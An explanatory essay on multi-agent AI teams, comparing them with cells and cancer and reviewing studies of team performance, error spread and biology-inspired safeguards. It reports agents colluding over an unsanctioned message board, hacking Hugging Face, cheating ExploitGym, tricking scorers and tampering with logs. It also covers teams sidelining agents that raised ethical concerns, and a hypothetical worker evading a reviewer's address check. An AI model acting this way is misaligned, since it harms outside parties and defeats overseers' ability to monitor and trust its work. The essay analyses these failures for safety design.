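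Animals descend from bodies that kept their cells in check long enough to reproduce. A new team of agents has no such ancestry, so its designers can't assume that its members will cooperate. But agents that cannot copy themselves don't undergo the kind of selection that drives cancer, which acts on cells as they multiply.

Operators can stop a faulty agent and start a fresh copy from a saved state, losing only what the agent had worked out but not written down. Policing agents this way loses less than policing people, who can't be restored from a backup. A team that includes both may therefore need to exempt its human members from some of the rules it applies to agents.

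The last and most serious difference is that agents, unlike tumour cells, can plan to deceive whoever monitors them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same name that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated software environments) used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had found a universal way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

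The agents found a way to communicate even though their operators had isolated them, much as glioblastoma cells repair their damaged network. This is clear evidence that agents can collude. A design that relies on prices or stress signals has to allow for agents that would fake them.

### When a team beats a single agent

Most teams fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks that a single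 agent could already do more than 45% of the time.

Coding is hard to divide between agents. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of agents more than 600 tasks in which each had to add a different feature to the same software. The pairs' success rate was on average 30% lower than that of one agent adding both features.

Mediratta and colleagues examined what would close this gap, using 155 pairs of tasks. In some pairs, the tasks clashed because both required changes to the same code. In the others, the work on the two tasks had to fit together. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 85 of the pairs. Cost is relative to one agent doing both tasks.

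| Arrangement | Success, clashing tasks | Success, fitting tasks | Cost, clashing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent assigns each task to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Second agent starts after the first finishes | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
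| As above, and each is given both tasks to solve jointly | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

A message channel alone made little difference. Success on the clashing tasks rose to 56% only when each agent also knew the other's task and had instructions to solve both. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation, a pair also gained from mutual understanding only when both agents pursued the shared target. These results suggest that connecting agents is not enough to give them a common goal, whereas Levin's account of cancer puts more weight on the connection itself.

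Agents that each succeeded at their own task could still fail together. When agents worked at the same time on clashing tasks, 58% of the failures were cases where each agent's work passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Even when every agent could run the tests for its own task, pairs succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent that had all the tests.

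A shared record helps with the simpler problem of agents unknowingly doing the same job. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), agents used shared records to claim tasks, which cut the share of completed work that repeated a teammate's from 78% to zero. The number of different tasks completed per round more than tripled. But coordination takes more work as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications each processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

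### How errors spread

The most widely used list of team failures comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of teams working and identified 14 ways that teams fail. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of the failures to poor specifications, 37% to breakdowns between agents and 21% to inadequate checking.

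Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so they could not pass errors to one another. Their mistakes reached the final result because nothing stopped them.

Errors do pass between agents that debate. Pitre and colleagues analysed 3,211 failed debates on subjects from medicine to finance, mostly between fairly small models. In the second round, after seeing one another's answers, agents made fewer reasoning errors but more often agreed on a wrong answer. Agents that had the right answer often gave it up. Enlarging a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger teams lost correct minority answers more often. Letting agents look up documents helped much more, cutting the failure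 rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Of 500 successful debates sampled, 91% also contained at least one error. Failed debates differed in that the agents didn't recover from their errors. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Healthy tissue can likewise function while containing many cells with dangerous mutations, so a team's designers may gain more from improving how the team corrects mistakes than from trying to prevent every one.

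### Good members, worse teams

Shen and colleagues found that a team can also behave worse than a single agent built on the same model. Ten of their 12 tasks were to write business proposals for situations in which US regulators had punished real companies. In one, a bank wanted higher profits from loans. The researchers scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the published principles that the developer, Anthropic, used to train the model.

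With Claude Opus 4.1, part of the gap in adherence arose because single agents refused the task more often, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters judged what 74 of the proposals would do if carried out, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two causes seem likely from the transcripts. A manager agent divided the work into narrow jobs, and constraints it left out of a job's description tended to disappear. When agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others did not reply and then stopped writing to them. The agents were isolating colleagues who behaved as the developer intended, whereas the body isolates or kills cells that endanger it.

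The result depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics nearly vanished in the business proposals and in a task about treating hospital patients, but it was as large as before in a task about recommending news. The researchers found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low. Better training of individual agents can therefore improve a team, but a developer has to test the team to know whether it has.

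Shen and colleagues also told some agents to ignore ethics and varied how many received this instruction. Teams with more ordinary agents produced more ethical proposals. Because the researchers instructed each bad agent directly, the experiment shows how such agents affect a team's work, but not whether they corrupt the others.

### Safeguards copied from cells

Banu's *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, published in July 2026, adapts mechanisms from cell biology for software. One safeguard imitates chaperone proteins, which help other proteins fold, by repairing badly formatted output. Another imitates the immune system by flagging agents that depart from their usual behaviour. A companion study, *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026), compares three more safeguards with plain alternatives. The first two rows below come from the July study and the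 rest from its companion.

| Task | Biological safeguard | Plain alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Repair badly formatted output | 56.2% | 5.5% (strict format check) |
| Recover from a faulty output by retrying | 99.6% (with details of the error) | 68.0% (blind retry) |
| Complete critical jobs when demand comes in bursts | 100% | 39.8% (simple budget) |
| Detect an attack when 40% of agents are compromised | 71–87% | About 5% or less (majority vote) |
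| Recognise that an agent is finishing, not stuck | 96% | 40% (similarity of its messages) |
| Recognise an agent that repeats itself exactly | 57% | 94% (similarity of its messages) |

Some of the plain alternatives are weaker than they need to be. Unlike the simple budget, the biological one received refills, which may explain part of its advantage. The biological budget also worked just as well for critical jobs without its most elaborate component, which imitates how cells sense an energy shortage.

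The majority vote could hardly have succeeded, because the compromised agents made up only 40% of the group and could not outvote the rest. In a simulated group of 20 with eight compromised agents, a compromised agent triggers a vote for an alarm about 98% of the time and an ordinary one about 1% of the time. Raising the alarm at four votes instead of ten would therefore detect the attack almost every time. With no compromised agents, it would give a false alarm in only about one check in 25,000. This lower threshold would detect the attack more often than the biological safeguard does, without using any idea from biology.

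Simulated agents are also easier to protect than real ones. The immune safeguard caught every compromised agent in the July study's simulations. When Banu tried it on a real language model, Gemma 4, it caught 20% of manipulative prompts and raised no false alarms. The safeguard modelled on DNA repair detected and reversed all the damage Banu introduced into an agent's settings. It compares the settings with a saved copy and restores them, as engineers already do with ordinary backups. Banu compared it only with systems that had no such protection.

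The July study reports where biology did not help. Evolutionary search found no better team designs than random changes did. A single capable model often did better work than a chain of specialised agents. In the companion study's bug-fixing tests, it scored 0.96 for quality and a chain of three agents scored 0.77. The safeguards also use extra tokens (pieces of text) and time. On one code-review task, monitoring added about 1,300 tokens to the 2,149 the model used alone, and 27 seconds to the 58 it took.

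Banu concludes that biology is a useful source of fixed rules, such as reserving resources for critical jobs, but not of better ways to search for solutions. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it limits what they show about the analogy. A rule that reserves resources works because of how the software enforces it, whether or not the agents resemble cells.

### People outside the collective

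The main objection to the analogy is that aligning the parts of a collective with the whole does not protect outsiders, and even a perfect copy of the body's mechanisms would not change that. OpenAI's agents cooperated well enough to work together for days, and their cooperation harmed Hugging Face. Shen and colleagues' teams of agents likewise served their clients better than single agents did, but in ways that harmed people such as borrowers and patients.

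People mostly refrain from harming one another because of sympathy, upbringing and law. None of these works by binding cells together, so designers who want AI collectives to respect outsiders will need models besides the cell.

One reply is to make people members of the collective, as Softmax hopes to do. If humans are parts of the whole, harming them damages it. But Levin has warned that large wholes treat their parts as disposable. A body sheds skin cells every day and kills infected cells, and this keeps it healthier. People who joined an AI collective on the same terms would avoid the risks of being outsiders, but the collective would treat them as replaceable.

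Membership would protect people only if it came with rights that cells lack, such as the right to refuse a task, to leave, and to change the collective's goals. A human organisation can offer these rights because its members can enforce them. People in an AI collective would need a way to enforce them even if the collective became more capable than they were.

Another reply is that a collective could care about people without absorbing them. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* includes in the cognitive light cone a "radius of care", the range of outcomes and other beings that an agent's goals take into account. A collective with a wide enough radius would protect outsiders as well as members. But the dimensions of a light cone need not grow together, so a collective could plan years ahead and act across the world while caring about nobody but its owner. Making it larger and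 better integrated would therefore not be enough to make it care about other people. Its designers would have to give it that concern directly, which is the ordinary problem of aligning AI with human values.

### A coding team

Suppose an online shop asks a team of agents to build a page where sellers can download their sales records. The files must not contain customers' home addresses. A planner divides the job between two workers, a reviewer approves the result, and all four can read and write a shared memory. The planner tells the first worker to collect "all order data" and doesn't say to leave out addresses. The second worker expects the data in a different format. The reviewer runs the existing tests, none of which checks for addresses, and approves the page.

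This rough estimate of the remedies' costs assumes that a single agent could attempt the whole job for $10 and that costs and success rates match those for clashing tasks in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. Two workers unaware of each other would then cost $11.70 per attempt and succeed 16% of the time, or about $73 per success.

Reconnection means giving the workers better access to each other and to the goal. Letting them exchange messages would, on its own, raise the cost of an attempt to $14.20 and barely change the cost per success, at $71. Also giving each worker the whole brief would raise the cost of an attempt to $27.40 but lower the cost per success to about $49. The first worker would then also learn of the rule about addresses. However, a false entry in the shared memory could mislead every agent at once, much as a few altered cells took over simulated tissues.

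In what Bennett calls delegation, the planner would set the aim and the essential rules and leave the methods to the workers. With a planner that has information on both tasks, an attempt would cost $15.80 and a success about $27. This is the cheapest of the team arrangements here, but a single agent costs less, at $16 per success. The saving depends on the planner, because the workers may never receive a rule that it leaves out. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests of other models, delegation used a third fewer tokens than a single agent on clashing tasks but succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the single agent.

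Policing would give the reviewer a specific test for addresses and the power to block the page. The reviewer should run on a different model from the workers, so that it is less likely to miss the same problems. Simply adding a reviewer may achieve little. In one of Shen and colleagues' software tasks, an agent approved another agent's plan to promote misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself, and basic review steps did not close the gap between teams and single agents.

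Stricter review takes more time and produces false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 5% of 200 good changes, someone would have to re-examine ten. A worker that knew about the test could also evade it, for example by storing the addresses under another name. The shop would therefore need some checks that the workers can't predict and a person to look into suspicious results.

All of these remedies depend on a good brief. If the shop's owner wanted to sell the addresses, better communication and delegation would help the team deliver them, and a reviewer that checked the work against the brief would approve it. The reviewer could protect the customers only if part of its standard came from someone else, such as a privacy regulator, and the owner could not switch that part off.
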